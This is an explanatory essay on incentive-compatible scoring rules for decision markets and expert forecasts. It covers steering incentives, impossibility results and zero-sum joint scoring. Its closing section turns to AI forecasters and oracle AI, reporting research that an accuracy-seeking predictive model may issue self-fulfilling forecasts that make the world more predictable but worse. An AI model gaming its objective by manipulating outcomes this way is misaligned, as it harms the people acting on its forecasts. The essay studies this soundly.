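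Leaving Othman and Sandholm's score undivided avoids the huge payments, but if the chance of building wind is 1%, Ben would lose only 90 cents by copying Ada's wind forecast. The incentive to be honest about wind can come only from the occasions when the company builds it. As those occasions become rarer, the incentive shrinks unless the payments grow.

Ben also has to believe that the company will build whatever the lottery selects. Suppose it selects wind after he has forecast 0.6 for solar and 0.2 for wind. The company already has his forecasts, and it could triple its chance of success by ignoring the draw. Chen and colleagues give the example of a project manager who would have to risk hiring the slower of two developers, and call this "simply not credible behavior". If Ben expects the company to build solar whatever the lottery selects, he again has no financial reason to tell the truth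 about wind.

A single decision will rarely expose a broken promise, because a company that always builds solar looks just like one that gave wind a 1% chance and drew solar. An independent person could run the draw in public, and a contract could bind the company to the result, but the company would be paying to give up a choice it will probably want back.

To avoid these drawbacks, *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes replacing the lottery with a proxy, in the simplest case a private signal the company already holds. The company could then always take the action that looks best, if it has such a signal for every action it asks about.

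## More than two outcomes: results of 2020 to 2025

When an investment can only succeed or fail, the probability of success is a full forecast. An expert who honestly reports a 0.6 chance of success has also told the company that the chance of failure is 0.4. This is why Othman and Sandholm's score could secure both the best action and a full forecast for it.

Suppose instead that a plant can make a loss, a modest profit or a large profit, which the company values at 0, 0.5 and 1. These values can reflect a dislike of risk, so a modest profit need not be half as much money as a large one. The expert gives three probabilities for each action. The company takes the action with the highest expected value, which is the chance of a large profit plus half the chance of a modest one.

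Actions with the same expected value can now be very different:

| Forecast | Loss | Modest profit | Large profit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mixed | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Gamble | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The company is indifferent between these three when it chooses, but afterwards it needs to know which one it has, for instance to decide how much cash to hold against a loss. In 2020 Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that if the company also wants to choose the best action, it can strictly reward an expert's honesty only about the expected value of that action.

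### A certain bad result scores best

The quadratic score extends easily to many outcomes. It equals twice the probability the expert gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. It is strictly proper for an ordinary event.

Oesterheld and Conitzer apply it to a decision in which the best action leads to m equally likely outcomes. An honest expert reports 1/m for each of them and earns

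2/m − m × (1/m²) = 1/m.

Another action is certain to end in one bad outcome. An honest forecast for that action earns 2 − 1 = 1, so the expert recommends it. If the possible results are profits of $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million, the best action makes $5.5 million on average and earns the expert 0.1. An action that is certain to make $1 million earns the expert 1, ten times as much.

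This is the same preference for predictable outcomes that led Cara to steer, but with three outcomes a bonus for success no longer removes it completely. Suppose the company adds a bonus of 100 times the value of the result to the quadratic score. The steady action earns the expert 50 + 1 = 51 on average. If the gamble is improved slightly, to a 0.504 chance of a large profit and a 0.496 chance of a loss, it becomes the better action but earns the expert only 50.4 + 0.5 = 50.9. A bigger bonus would fix this case, but it would still fail for some other pair of actions with expected values even closer together.

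### Why the real line has no room for a better score

Theorem 3.1 of Oesterheld and Conitzer covers every payment rule under which an expert can do no better than recommend the best action and describe its outcomes honestly. Under such a rule, the expert can expect the same pay from a false forecast for that action as from the true one. This happens whenever the false forecast has the correct expected value, that value is strictly between the worst and best possible values, and the forecast gives some probability to every outcome that could occur.

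The proof about Ada and Ben does not show this, because they agreed about everything the company would observe. An expert who expects a steady profit and one who expects a gamble disagree about what will happen to the plant the company builds. The company could easily use payments to tell these two experts apart if it didn't also need the payments to rank the actions.

Oesterheld and Conitzer remark that the result depends on a lack of "space" among the real numbers. To see what this means, suppose a payment rule strictly rewarded honesty about the full forecast. The truthful expected score, T, would then be strictly convex. The mixed forecast in the table lies halfway between the other two, so an honest expert would expect a lower payment for it than the average expected payment for the other two. The expected payments to honest experts whose action is worth 0.5 would therefore span a range,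 depending on the rest of the forecast. The same would be true at every other expected value between 0 and 1.

An expert may have one action worth 0.50 and another worth 0.51. To keep this expert from steering, every amount in the range for 0.51 must be at least as high as every amount in the range for 0.50. The ranges for different expected values therefore cannot overlap, except at their ends, so each contains a fraction that lies in no other range. Fractions can be numbered first, second, third and so on, but there are too many expected values between 0 and 1 to number this way, so they cannot each have their own range.

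This rules out a score that rewards full honesty at every expected value. A second step also rules out one that does so at only a few values, such as exactly 0.5. Suppose an honest expert expected pay of 0.9 for the steady action and 0.8 for the gamble. A blend of 99% gamble and 1% certain large profit is worth 0.505, more than the steady action, so it must pay an honest expert at least 0.9. But because T is convex, the blend can pay at most 99% of 0.8 plus 1% of the pay for a certain large profit. As the 1% shrinks toward zero, this limit falls toward 0.8, which contradicts the minimum of 0.9. Honest experts whose actions have the same expected value must therefore expect the same pay, K.

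A lie earns K as well. Suppose the truth is the steady forecast, which gives no chance of a loss, and the expert reports the mixed forecast, which is an equal blend of the steady forecast and the gamble and gives a 0.25 chance of a loss. If the mixed forecast were true, reporting it would earn K. That K is the average of what the same report earns when the steady forecast is true and what it earns when the gamble is true. Neither amount can exceed K, since honesty would earn K in both cases, so both must equal K. The expert therefore loses nothing by lying.

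The condition about possible outcomes leaves the company only the power to impose a heavy fine if something happens that the expert had called impossible. It can do this because an honest expert never has to pay the fine. But the expert can avoid the fine by giving every outcome at least a tiny probability, so the company learns little from it.

### What the company can still learn

If an expert honestly reports an expected value of 0.6, the chance of a loss could be anything from 0 to 0.4. With only two outcomes, it would be exactly 0.4. The company wanted to know the chance of a loss, but the report gives it only an upper limit.

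Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem also shows that, apart from degenerate cases, the expert's pay must rise linearly with the value of the result. The pay for a modest profit must be exactly halfway between the pay for a loss and the pay for a large profit. Otherwise, the expert would expect different amounts from the steady action and the gamble after submitting the same report. Under every such contract, the expert therefore either buys shares in the project, as with two outcomes, or receives a fixed share for free.

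Asking the same expert in two stages does not get around the limit. Suppose a company first chooses an action on the basis of expected values and then, once the choice is final, pays the expert for a full forecast under the ordinary quadratic score. Honesty is strictly best in the second stage, but an expert who knows that stage is coming will recommend an action with a predictable outcome in the first. The company would need to get the full forecast from someone with no influence on the choice.

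The company can also merge outcomes. If it counts any profit as a success, only two outcomes remain, and it can get the exact chance of a loss. It must then choose the action least likely to make a loss, so it would choose the steady plant over one with a 0.8 chance of a large profit and a 0.2 chance of a loss.

Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a third way to avoid the problem, which requires an expert who ranks two kinds of reward in strict order. For example, the expert might care first about money, and consider a public accuracy ranking only when two options pay the same. The company could then pay money based on the value of the result and award ranking points based on the accuracy of the full forecast. But if the expert would give up even a small sum for a better place in the ranking, the expert again has a reason to steer the company's choice.

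The company can also reward honest forecasts of things that its choice does not affect. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the company privately observes some evidence before acting, such as a supplier's bid, and the expert submits a plan for each possible bid. The company can use the quadratic score for the expert's forecast of the bid, because no recommendation can make the bid easier to predict. The company can still get full, honest forecasts for every action, however many outcomes there are, by randomizing over all the actions and dividing the score by the probability of the action taken.

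### An earlier score that promised more

Chen and Kash had proposed a score for decisions with many outcomes in 2011. If μ is the reported expected value of the action taken and y is the value of the actual outcome, the expert receives

2μy − μ².

When the true expected value is v, the expert expects a score of v² − (μ − v)². This is Othman and Sandholm's score with expected value in place of the chance of success, and it works in the same way, provided that values are never negative. If one action is worth 2 and another is worth −3, an expert could earn 9 by steering the company to the second but only 4 by being honest. The company can prevent this by adding a constant to all its values.

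Chen and Kash also wrote that the score is quasi-strictly proper, which is true for two outcomes but false for three or more. Their definition requires any false forecast for the action taken to lower the expert's pay. Suppose the expert knows that the chosen plant will make a modest profit. An honest report has μ = 0.5 and earns 0.25. A false report of an even chance of a loss or a large profit also has μ = 0.5 and earns the same.

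The error comes from a lemma that requires a strictly convex function of the whole forecast. The square of the expected value is strictly convex in the expected value but not in the whole forecast, because it is constant across forecasts with the same expected value. By Theorem 3.1, replacing the square with another function would not help.

Chen and colleagues were more careful in their 2014 paper, where they proved that an expert can be strictly rewarded for both the best recommendation and a full forecast of its outcomes if a strictly convex function represents the decision maker's preferences. For a decision maker who maximizes expected value, they said only that a convex function exists. Their definition requires the function to give a higher number to a better action, but it allows different numbers for two actions that the decision maker considers equally good. The definition alone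 therefore doesn't rule out a strictly convex function that follows expected value and uses the rest of the forecast to break ties. The argument above does rule it out, because such a function would need a separate range of numbers for each expected value.

### Accuracy and good choices as separate goals

Quasi-strict properness requires both that forecasts be accurate and that the expert not gain by steering. In October 2025, Boeken and colleagues separated these requirements. They call a conditional forecast correct only if it is both observationally correct, meaning true about the actions that might be taken after the report, and counterfactually correct, meaning true about all the others. When Cara told the truth about solar but overstated wind as 0.51, the company built wind and would check only her false forecast. Her report was therefore counterfactually correct but observationally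 false.

A payment rule is proper in one of these senses if the expert's best reports always include one of that kind, and strictly proper if they are all of that kind. Othman and Sandholm's quasi-strict properness combines strict observational properness with ordinary counterfactual properness. Boeken and colleagues use a separate term, incentive compatibility, for payments under which the expert's best reports are the ones that lead to the best results for the decision maker.

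Their model also covers forecasts whose readers follow no announced rule, such as drivers who choose a road after hearing a traffic forecast. Its one assumption is that the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. A traffic forecast may change which road people take, but not the chance of a jam on a road given that they take it. Their Theorem 2 shows that ordinary scores then fail more badly than under argmax.

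Suppose the chance of a jam is 0.5 on road A and 0.1 on road B. For some reason, drivers take B only if the forecast for it is exactly 0.2, and otherwise take A. An honest forecaster sends them to A and expects a quadratic score of 0.75. A forecaster who reports 0.2 for B sends them to B and expects

1 − 0.1 × 0.9 − (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.90.

The profitable lie here is about the road that everyone uses, whereas Cara's was only about the plant that the company didn't build. The payer will check this forecast and could discover over many days that it is wrong, but the forecaster still earns more than an honest one would.

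The proof of Theorem 2 constructs an example like this for any ordinary score under which a slightly false forecast of an easy event earns more than an honest forecast of a hard one. The problem can remain even when drivers respond with some randomness. If they take B with probability 0.55 after a forecast of 0.2 and with probability 0.05 otherwise, the honest forecaster expects a score of about 0.76 and the dishonest one about 0.83. Dividing the score by the chosen road's probability of being chosen would fix this, but the payer would have to know the probabilities, which is hard when thousands of drivers are choosing.

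Othman and Sandholm's score fails in the same way if the company's decision rule is strange enough. Suppose the company builds a plant with a 0.8 chance of success only if the forecast for it is 0.7, and otherwise builds one with a 0.5 chance. An honest expert expects a score of 0.25, while an expert who reports 0.7 for the first plant expects 0.63. A payment formula that works for argmax therefore does not guarantee honesty under an arbitrary rule.

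### A small reward for accuracy

For a decision maker who takes the action with the highest forecast expected value, Boeken and colleagues have a more encouraging result. Their Theorem 4 pays the expert the value of the outcome plus a small reward for accuracy:

pay = value of the outcome + Δ × accuracy score.

Both the values and the accuracy score must lie between 0 and 1. The accuracy score can be any ordinary strictly proper score, such as the quadratic score after adding 1 and halving. With two outcomes, this is the quadratic score used for Cara. By the theorem, the expert will then get the best action taken and honestly report that action's entire distribution of outcomes. This seems to contradict Theorem 3.1.

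The explanation is that the company must also know in advance that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than Δ, whatever the expert believes. Suppose Δ is 0.1 and one action is the steady plant, which pays an honest expert 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. If the other action has probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for a loss, a modest profit and a large profit, it is worth 0.65 and pays an honest expert about 0.72, so the expert recommends it, as the company would want. But if its probabilities are 0.3, 0.36 and 0.34, it is worth only 0.52 and pays about 0.587. The expert then steers the company to the steady plant, although the other action is better.

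The condition excludes the second case. The proof of Theorem 3.1 also no longer works, because it compares actions with almost equal expected values. If the company knows that an expert will never have to choose between an action worth 0.50 and one worth 0.51, the amounts that honest experts earn at those two values can overlap. This leaves enough room on the real line to reward the rest of the forecast.

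Boeken and colleagues suggest that such a gap is plausible when the choice is whether to take a bold step, like a risky operation or a big marketing campaign. It becomes harder to believe as the number of actions grows. Ten actions that are all more than Δ apart, with values between 0 and 1, require a Δ below 1/9. The company must also be sure of the gap before it hears from the expert. (Strictly speaking, the payments meet only half of the paper's definition of incentive compatibility. Every report that is best for the expert is also best for the company, but a report that leads to the best action and misdescribes its outcomes is good for the company's choice and still costs the expert money.)

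### What the company loses without a known gap

If the company cannot be sure of a gap, it can still use these payments and accept a limited loss. Let e be the weight on accuracy, and let R be the range of the truthful accuracy score, meaning the difference between the most and the least that an honest forecaster can expect from it. Suppose action a is the best for the company, but the expert gets it to take action b. Once b is the action taken, the expert does best by forecasting it honestly, so the expert must expect at least as much from an honest forecast of b as from an honest forecast of a:

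value(b) + e T(b) ≥ value(a) + e T(a).

Rearranging gives

value(a) − value(b) ≤ e [T(b) − T(a)] ≤ e R.

The chosen action is therefore at most eR worse than the best one, and the expert still has a strict incentive to forecast its outcomes honestly. Theorem 4 is a special case, because if every other action is more than eR worse than the best, the expert can only choose the best. The inequality also shows that Theorem 4 limits the weight more than necessary. With three outcomes, an honest forecaster's rescaled quadratic score is between 2/3 and 1, so R is 1/3 and the weight could be three times the gap.

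The table shows the trade-off for three outcomes. A large profit is worth $10 million to the company, which pays the expert $100,000 per point. The last column shows what the expert loses by describing a guaranteed modest profit as a 50-50 chance of a loss or a large profit.

| Weight on accuracy | Most the company can lose through a worse choice | Cost to the expert of the false forecast |
|---|---|---|
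| 0.3 | $1,000,000 | $22,500 |
| 0.03 | $100,000 | $2,250 |
| 0.003 | $10,000 | $225 |

The company can lose almost the full amount in the middle column when the best action makes the three outcomes almost equally likely and the alternative makes one outcome certain. To restore the $22,500 penalty at the lowest weight, the company would have to multiply all payments by 100. The expert would then receive $10 million per point, the entire value of the project. The company could charge a fixed fee in return, but the expert would then bear all the risk.

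Under these payments, an expert who steers must also lie about the better action to keep the company from taking it. The company can remove this motive by changing its decision rule. If it announces that it will take the action with the highest sum of expected value and e times the truthful accuracy score, it will take the same actions a steering expert would have led it to, and the expert can tell the truth about the other actions without losing anything. The sum is a strictly convex function of the forecast, so the lemma that failed for Chen and Kash's score now applies, and the payments are quasi-strictly proper for the new rule. Under this rule the company slightly prefers predictable outcomes, and Chen and colleagues had shown that preferences of this kind are compatible with full honesty about the recommended action.

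### Seeing the same action twice

The company can avoid even this small loss if it observes two independent results of the action it takes. Boeken and colleagues propose paying forecasters according to an unbiased estimate of the distance between the forecast and the true distribution, which removes the extra pay for predictable outcomes. They prove that if the unbiased estimate is based on a strictly proper score, a forecaster's report is optimal only if it is truthful about the action taken.

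For the quadratic score, one such estimate is simple. Suppose the company builds two plants of the recommended type. It averages the expert's quadratic scores for the two results and deducts 1 if the results are the same. An expert who forecasts the steady plant honestly scores 1 each time and always loses 1, for a total of 0. An expert who forecasts the gamble honestly scores 0.5 each time and loses 1 half the time, which also averages 0. A false forecast lowers the expert's average total by the sum of the squared errors in its probabilities. If the expert reports the mixed forecast for the steady plant, the reduction is 0.375.

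On its own, this payment gives the expert no reason to care which type of plant the company builds. But the company can add the average value of the two results to the payment. The expert's expected pay is then the expected value of the action minus the penalty for error, so the expert does best by getting the best action chosen and describing all its outcomes truthfully. This works without any gap between the actions and with any positive weight on accuracy.

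Theorem 3.1 allows the expert to hold any belief about what the company will observe, so it doesn't cover cases where the company knows that two results are independent and have the same distribution. That knowledge is more plausible for a treatment given to many unrelated patients than for two power plants in the same economy. If a recession would ruin both plants and a boom would enrich both, their results would always match. An expert who forecasts the gamble honestly then expects an accuracy payment of −0.5, while the payment for the steady plant is still 0, so the expert again has a reason to steer the company toward the more predictable plant.

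## Several forecasters: markets in 2010 and zero-sum competition in 2024

A company that sees only one result of its action can still stop paying extra for predictable outcomes if it has a second forecast of that result. Under the quadratic score, forecasters who report r and w for an action with true success probability p expect T(p) − (r − p)² and T(p) − (w − p)². If the company pays the first forecaster the difference between the two scores, T(p) cancels and the forecaster expects

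(w − p)² − (r − p)².

Only the two errors matter now. A predictable outcome earns no more than a coin flip unless the other forecaster gets it wrong.

Prediction markets pay traders this way, with the previous trader's forecast as w. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that when a market also makes a decision, these payments create a new motive for steering. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson showed that scoring forecasters against each other can remove that motive if every forecaster knows the true probabilities.

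### Paying for improvements

In a market of Hanson's design, the company posts a starting forecast. Any trader can replace the current forecast, and later receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. If three traders move a forecast from 0.2 to 0.4, then to 0.6 and then to 0.75, the scores for 0.4 and 0.6 cancel out. The company pays only the score for 0.75 minus the score for 0.2, so a hundred traders cost no more than one who makes the whole correction.

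For an ordinary event, subtracting the old forecast's score doesn't remove the incentive to be honest. A trader can't change that score, so the best policy is to maximize the score of the new forecast.

In a decision market, the company keeps one such forecast, or price, for each action. When trading ends, it takes the action with the highest price and pays traders only for their changes to that price. In Othman and Sandholm's Example 2, the prices are 0.8 for one action and 0.2 for the other, which we can again call solar and wind. The last trader knows that the true probabilities of success are 0.8 and 0.75. The table uses Othman and Sandholm's score, which pays 2r − r² for success and −r² for failure, where r is the price.

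| Prices after the last trade (solar, wind) | Company builds | Expected score of new price | Expected score of old price | Trader's expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.75 (honest) | Solar | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.81 | Wind | 0.559 | 0.26 | 0.299 |
| 0.74, 0.75 | Wind | 0.5625 | 0.26 | 0.3025 |

The trader knows that the wind price is far too low, but can earn nothing by correcting it honestly, because the company then builds solar and ignores the correction. Raising wind just past 0.8 gets wind built and earns about 0.30. (Othman and Sandholm give the gain as about 0.15, which corresponds to payments half this size.)

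The third column shows the guarantee for a single expert: honesty has the highest score, and a lone expert would lose about 0.08 by telling the first lie. But the market also subtracts the old price's score from the trader's, which is 0.64 if the company builds solar and only 0.26 if it builds wind. Chen and Kash explain that a trader can't control the subtracted amount in an ordinary market, but in a decision market it depends on the trader's own report. A trader can therefore increase the difference either by forecasting well or by steering the company to a plant that the previous trader got badly wrong.

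### Theorem 8

Theorem 8 of the 2010 paper shows that in a market using any quasi-strictly proper score for argmax, there are some prices and beliefs at which the last trader earns more by misreporting.

The last row of the table shows why. Suppose the solar price is right, the wind price is wrong, and solar is the better plant. An honest trader earns nothing, but a trader who corrects the wind price and pushes the solar price below it is paid for the correction. That payment is positive under any score that strictly rewards accuracy. The trader loses nothing on the false solar price, because the company builds wind instead.

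The last trader therefore prefers the plant whose price was furthest from its true chance of success, however bad that plant is. If wind's true chance in the example were 0.1, the trader could lower wind from 0.2 to 0.1 and solar to 0.05, so that the company chooses wind. The trader would earn only 0.01, but the company's chance of success would fall from 0.8 to 0.1.

Chen and colleagues describe the same temptation for a project manager who is hiring one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%. A trader who believes the right figures are 70% and 80% can profit from correcting A's price only if the manager hires A. The trader can get A hired and collect the payment by pretending that B is incompetent and pushing B's price below 70%.

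### Why later traders leave the false price alone

After the lie in the last row of the table, the next informed trader can undo the damage by restoring solar from 0.74 to 0.8. Solar then gets built, and the trader earns 0.06² = 0.0036.

A later trader earns nothing by correcting the other lie, which puts wind at 0.81. Lowering wind to 0.75 causes the company to build solar, and the solar price was already correct. Chen and Kash therefore conclude that the market may get stuck. They also call this lie "safe" for the liar, who owes nothing if somebody does correct the wind price, because the company then builds solar and the liar never changed the solar price.

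A later trader could still make a small profit of 0.0036 with a second lie, by correcting wind to 0.75 and lowering solar to 0.74. Wind would remain the company's choice. A third trader would then have a reason to restore the solar price. In a busy market, these two trades might correct both prices, but the company can't count on two more trades for such small sums just before the market closes.

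Chen and Kash point out that the stuck price could also move if traders' beliefs differed slightly. Suppose the next trader believes 0.79 for solar and 0.74 for wind. Correcting both prices honestly would now earn 0.01² = 0.0001, because the solar price moves too, but keeping wind ahead by lowering solar below 0.74 would earn 0.07² = 0.0049.

### Faith in the final price

Chen and Kash also offer a more hopeful reply, which applies to traders who believe that the final prices will be right whatever anyone does in the meantime. In Example 2, such a trader expects the company to build solar in any case. The score to be subtracted is then fixed, as in an ordinary market, so the trader has no reason to try to steer the decision. Even the ordinary quadratic score would be good enough for such traders.

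This faith is hard to justify near the close of trading, when the last trader knows that nobody will have time to correct a lie. It also gives nobody a reason to correct a wind price of 0.2 or 0.81, because a trader who is sure that the company will build solar expects it to cancel every payment for wind. If everyone relies on somebody else to get the price right, the final price may be wrong.

The company could instead stop subtracting the old score. A trader who expects to be the last would then be paid like the single expert and have no reason to steer. But the scores would no longer cancel, and each honest trader would cost the company 0.64 on average under the score in the table. To limit the expense, Chen and Kash suggest making this offer to one randomly selected trader every hour or day.

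Choosing the action at random isn't enough to make forecasts honest. If each action is chosen with probability proportional to its forecast, a trader who finds correct prices of 0.8 and 0.7 does best by moving both to 0.75, so the company can no longer tell which action is better. Dividing each score by the probability of choosing the action taken would restore the incentive to be honest, but the company would have to stop always choosing the action with the best forecast. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still cites Othman and Sandholm's manipulation to explain why it is hard to make real decisions with a market.

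### Two forecasters who know the same thing

Hudson's scheme also pays differences in score, but compares each forecaster with rivals instead of with an earlier price. Each forecaster receives an ordinary strictly proper score for the action taken, minus the average score of the other forecasters. The payments add up to zero, though the company can also give everyone a fixed fee.

The scheme also needs a new decision rule, because the forecasters may disagree. The company judges each action only by the most favorable forecast it has received for that action, then takes the action for which that forecast is best. Hudson calls this the optimistic-max rule.

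Suppose Cara now has a rival, Dan, and both know that solar would succeed with probability 0.5 and wind with probability 0.25. The company uses the quadratic score, which let a single expert in Cara's position gain by steering. The table shows what Cara can expect if Dan is honest.

| Cara's report (solar, wind) | Company builds | Cara's expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 (honest) | Solar | 0 |
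| 0.2, 0.25 | Solar | −0.09 |
| 0, 0.25 | Solar | −0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.51 | Wind | −0.0676 |
| 0.5, 0 | Solar | 0 |

Cara's forecast for solar used to go untested if she understated it. Now Dan's forecast of 0.5 gets solar built anyway, and the more she understates it, the more she loses to him. If the company instead followed the more pessimistic forecaster, Cara could block any plant by calling it hopeless, and her forecast would never be tested.

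If she overstates wind, the company still builds the wrong plant, but she loses money because Dan has the better wind forecast. She no longer benefits from wind being easier to predict, because Dan benefits equally. Only the last lie costs her nothing, and it is about a plant that the company doesn't build.

### The proof of Theorem 2

Hudson's Theorem 2 states that this scheme is quasi-strictly proper for two or more forecasters. With several forecasters, the term describes equilibria, which are sets of reports where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report. It means that everyone reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the company takes the best action and all the forecasters tell the truth about it.

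The proof begins with a lemma that every forecaster's expected payment is zero in equilibrium. A forecaster who reports honestly about every action never has a negative expected payment, because no rival can have a higher expected score on whichever action the company takes. So no forecaster has a negative expected payment in equilibrium, and since the payments add up to zero, none has a positive one either. To show that a set of reports is not an equilibrium, it is therefore enough to find one forecaster who could expect a positive payment by changing their report.

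In the example of Cara and Dan, the better plant has a 0.5 chance of success. If either of them gives a plant a forecast above 0.5, the company builds a plant with such a forecast, and that forecast must be false. Suppose the company builds the wind plant because Dan gives it a forecast of 0.6. Cara can forecast wind truthfully without changing the choice, because the company uses only Dan's higher forecast. Her expected score is then 0.35² = 0.1225, which is more than zero. Forecasts above 0.5 therefore can't occur in equilibrium.

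Now suppose a forecaster understates solar. For example, both forecasters might report 0.2 for it, and the company builds wind. Either forecaster can switch to the honest forecast of 0.5. The first step ruled out any forecast above 0.5, so this is enough to get solar built, and the forecaster who switched expects 0.3² = 0.09. (A tie-breaking order settles the case in which another plant also has a forecast of 0.5.) This rules out understatement too, so the only forecast left for solar is the true one.

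The same proof works for any number of outcomes, and the company only needs to rank forecasts consistently. Oesterheld and Conitzer's limit for a single expert doesn't apply, because the payments no longer have to rank the actions. Honest forecasters expect a payment of zero from every action. If both forecasters know that a plant will make a modest profit, one who instead forecasts equal chances of a loss and a large profit loses 1.5 points under the quadratic score.

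Forecasts for untaken actions can still be false, but large errors are risky. In Example 2, the probabilities are 0.8 for solar and 0.75 for wind. If Dan reports 0.2 for wind, Cara can raise her wind forecast just past 0.8, get wind built and win about 0.30 from him. This stops being profitable once Dan's forecast is within 0.05 of the truth, because Cara would have to exaggerate by that much herself. In equilibrium, the forecast for a close runner-up can therefore be only slightly wrong. With more outcomes, how large the errors can be also depends on the score. The logarithmic score deters forecasters more strongly than the quadratic score from calling a possible outcome impossible, because its penalty is infinite if that outcome occurs.

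### Averaging the forecasts, or testing every disagreement

A company may not want to ignore the less favorable forecasts it receives. Under Theorem 3, it can average the forecasts for each action and choose the action with the best average, if there are exactly two forecasters. The company's preferences must also satisfy the independence axiom, as they do when it maximizes expected value. The axiom means that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which of the two the company prefers.

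Averaging gives a bad forecast more influence than the optimistic rule does when the other forecaster fails to anticipate it. Suppose Dan honestly reports 0.5 for solar and 0.25 for wind, while Cara reports 0 and 0.3. The averages are 0.25 for solar and 0.275 for wind, so the company builds wind, and Cara loses only 0.0025. This is not an equilibrium, because if Dan had reported 0.6 for solar, the company would have built solar and he would have won 0.24. But he would have had to know what Cara was going to report, whereas under the optimistic rule his honest report was enough to get solar built.

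With three forecasters, averaging can fail even in equilibrium. Suppose the truth is again 0.8 for solar and 0.75 for wind, and all three report 0 for solar and 0.75 for wind. The company builds wind and everyone earns zero. One forecaster alone can raise solar's average to at most one third, while wind's average stays at 0.5 or more, so no one can profit alone from the truth about solar. Two forecasters together could get solar built and win 0.32 each from the third. Theorem 4 therefore restores the result for larger groups by restricting it to equilibria that no subset of forecasters would want to leave.

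Theorem 5 gives a stronger result, in which full honesty, even about untaken actions, is the only equilibrium. The company announces that it will take an action the forecasters disagree about, if there is one, and otherwise the action with the best forecast. Suppose Cara and Dan both give wind a false forecast of 0.5 when its true chance is 0.25. If Dan switches to 0.25, wind becomes the only disputed plant, the company builds it, and he expects to win 0.0625. Only completely honest reports leave no such opportunity. The forecasters then agree about everything, and the company builds the best plant, with no randomness.

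This doesn't contradict the 2010 theorem, which concerns a single expert. Here a rival can get any false forecast tested by disagreeing with it.

The drawback is extreme sensitivity to error. If Cara and Dan agree about solar and wind but give a hopeless third plant chances of 0.010 and 0.011, the company has to build the third plant. Hudson notes that even slight noise makes the choice unrelated to the company's preferences. The optimistic rule is much less sensitive. If no forecast is off by more than 0.01, the chosen plant is at most 0.02 worse than the best.

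The paper also makes the scheme more practical. A company with a thousand possible projects can split them in half, ask for forecasts about choosing from each half, keep the better half and repeat until one is left, which takes about ten rounds (Theorem 7). Among symmetric payments, only zero-sum ones can be quasi-strictly proper (Theorem 6), so the incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

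### What makes the two schemes different

Both schemes pay the difference between two scores for the action taken, and Cara's trick against Dan's wind forecast of 0.2 is the same as the one in Example 2. In the market, however, the false 0.2 is an old price, and nobody loses anything by leaving it there. In Hudson's scheme, it is Dan's own forecast, and he loses whatever Cara wins, so he has a reason to correct it before she can exploit it.

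Together, the traders in a market receive the score of the final price minus the score of the starting price. In Example 2, that total can be about 0.30 if the company builds wind, but it is zero for an honest solar price, so the traders prefer wind even as a group. Cara and Dan, by contrast, always receive the same total. In the discussion of *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a post about this work, Hudson remarks that a decision market becomes efficient once it can pair off its entrants in contests like theirs. But the company could then question the experts directly.

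The guarantee depends on the forecasters knowing the same things. Suppose both know that solar has a 0.6 chance, but Cara has also researched wind and knows its chance is 0.5. Dan knows only that it is either 0.5 or 0.1, with equal probability, so his honest forecast is 0.3. If Cara reports 0.61 for wind, the company builds the worse plant and her expected score is 0.2² − 0.11² ≈ 0.028. She gains by steering the company to the plant she knows more about than Dan does. Dan could protect himself by reporting 0.5, because Cara would want wind built only if its chance were 0.5, but that report would not be his honest forecast. Hudson leaves the theory of unequal information to future work, although simulated forecasters with different information stayed honest in the paper's experiments.

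The payments also don't discourage collusion. If Cara and Dan agree to tell the same lie, each still expects a payment of zero, so any bribe to the pair is pure profit. Each could earn more by secretly breaking the agreement, but they may not be very tempted to if they expect to work together again.

Bribing one forecaster can also be cheap. With solar at 0.50, wind at 0.49 and pay of $1,000 per point, a single expert lost $9.90 by steering the decision under Othman and Sandholm's score. In the zero-sum scheme, Cara only has to overstate wind by slightly more than 0.01, which costs her about 10 cents.

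A company with two experts can more simply pay one with shares in the project for recommending an action, and pay the other the quadratic score for forecasting the outcomes of that action. The first wants the best action, and the second can't affect the choice. This works even if the experts have different information, but unlike Hudson's scheme, it requires the company to put a value on the result in order to pay the first expert.

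### Honest bets and the question of causation

A dispute in 2025 concerned a different problem, which can distort prices even if no trader is trying to steer the decision. The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, criticized futarchy, Hanson's name for government by decision markets. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The market flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the bets on the other. A sensible trader pays more for B, because if others discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. B's price then estimates its chance of heads given that the market chooses it, but the decision maker wanted to know what would happen if it flipped B. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agreed that such prices are badly biased, but only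 when new information arrives after the price forms and before the decision. His remedies include announcing the moment of decision and letting insiders trade, and *Decision Selection Bias* also proposes randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the market approves. These remedies don't address Othman and Sandholm's example, in which the last trader already knows both probabilities and no information arrives later, but the trader still profits from the false wind price.

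## Tests with AI forecasters, people and markets

The expert in the 2010 theorem can be an AI system. Developers train many AI systems by scoring their predictions, and the score takes the place of the expert's pay. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that the usual training loss for large language models is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

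Some AI safety researchers have proposed limiting very capable systems to this kind of work. An *oracle AI* would forecast what will happen and leave all action to people, which might make it safer than a system that pursues its own goals. But people act on forecasts, so an oracle AI can still affect what happens.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that predicts share prices. If it forecasts a fall and its users sell, the price falls and the forecast comes true. The paper warns that a system aiming for accuracy would favor forecasts that make the world easier to predict, and that these forecasts may also make the world worse.

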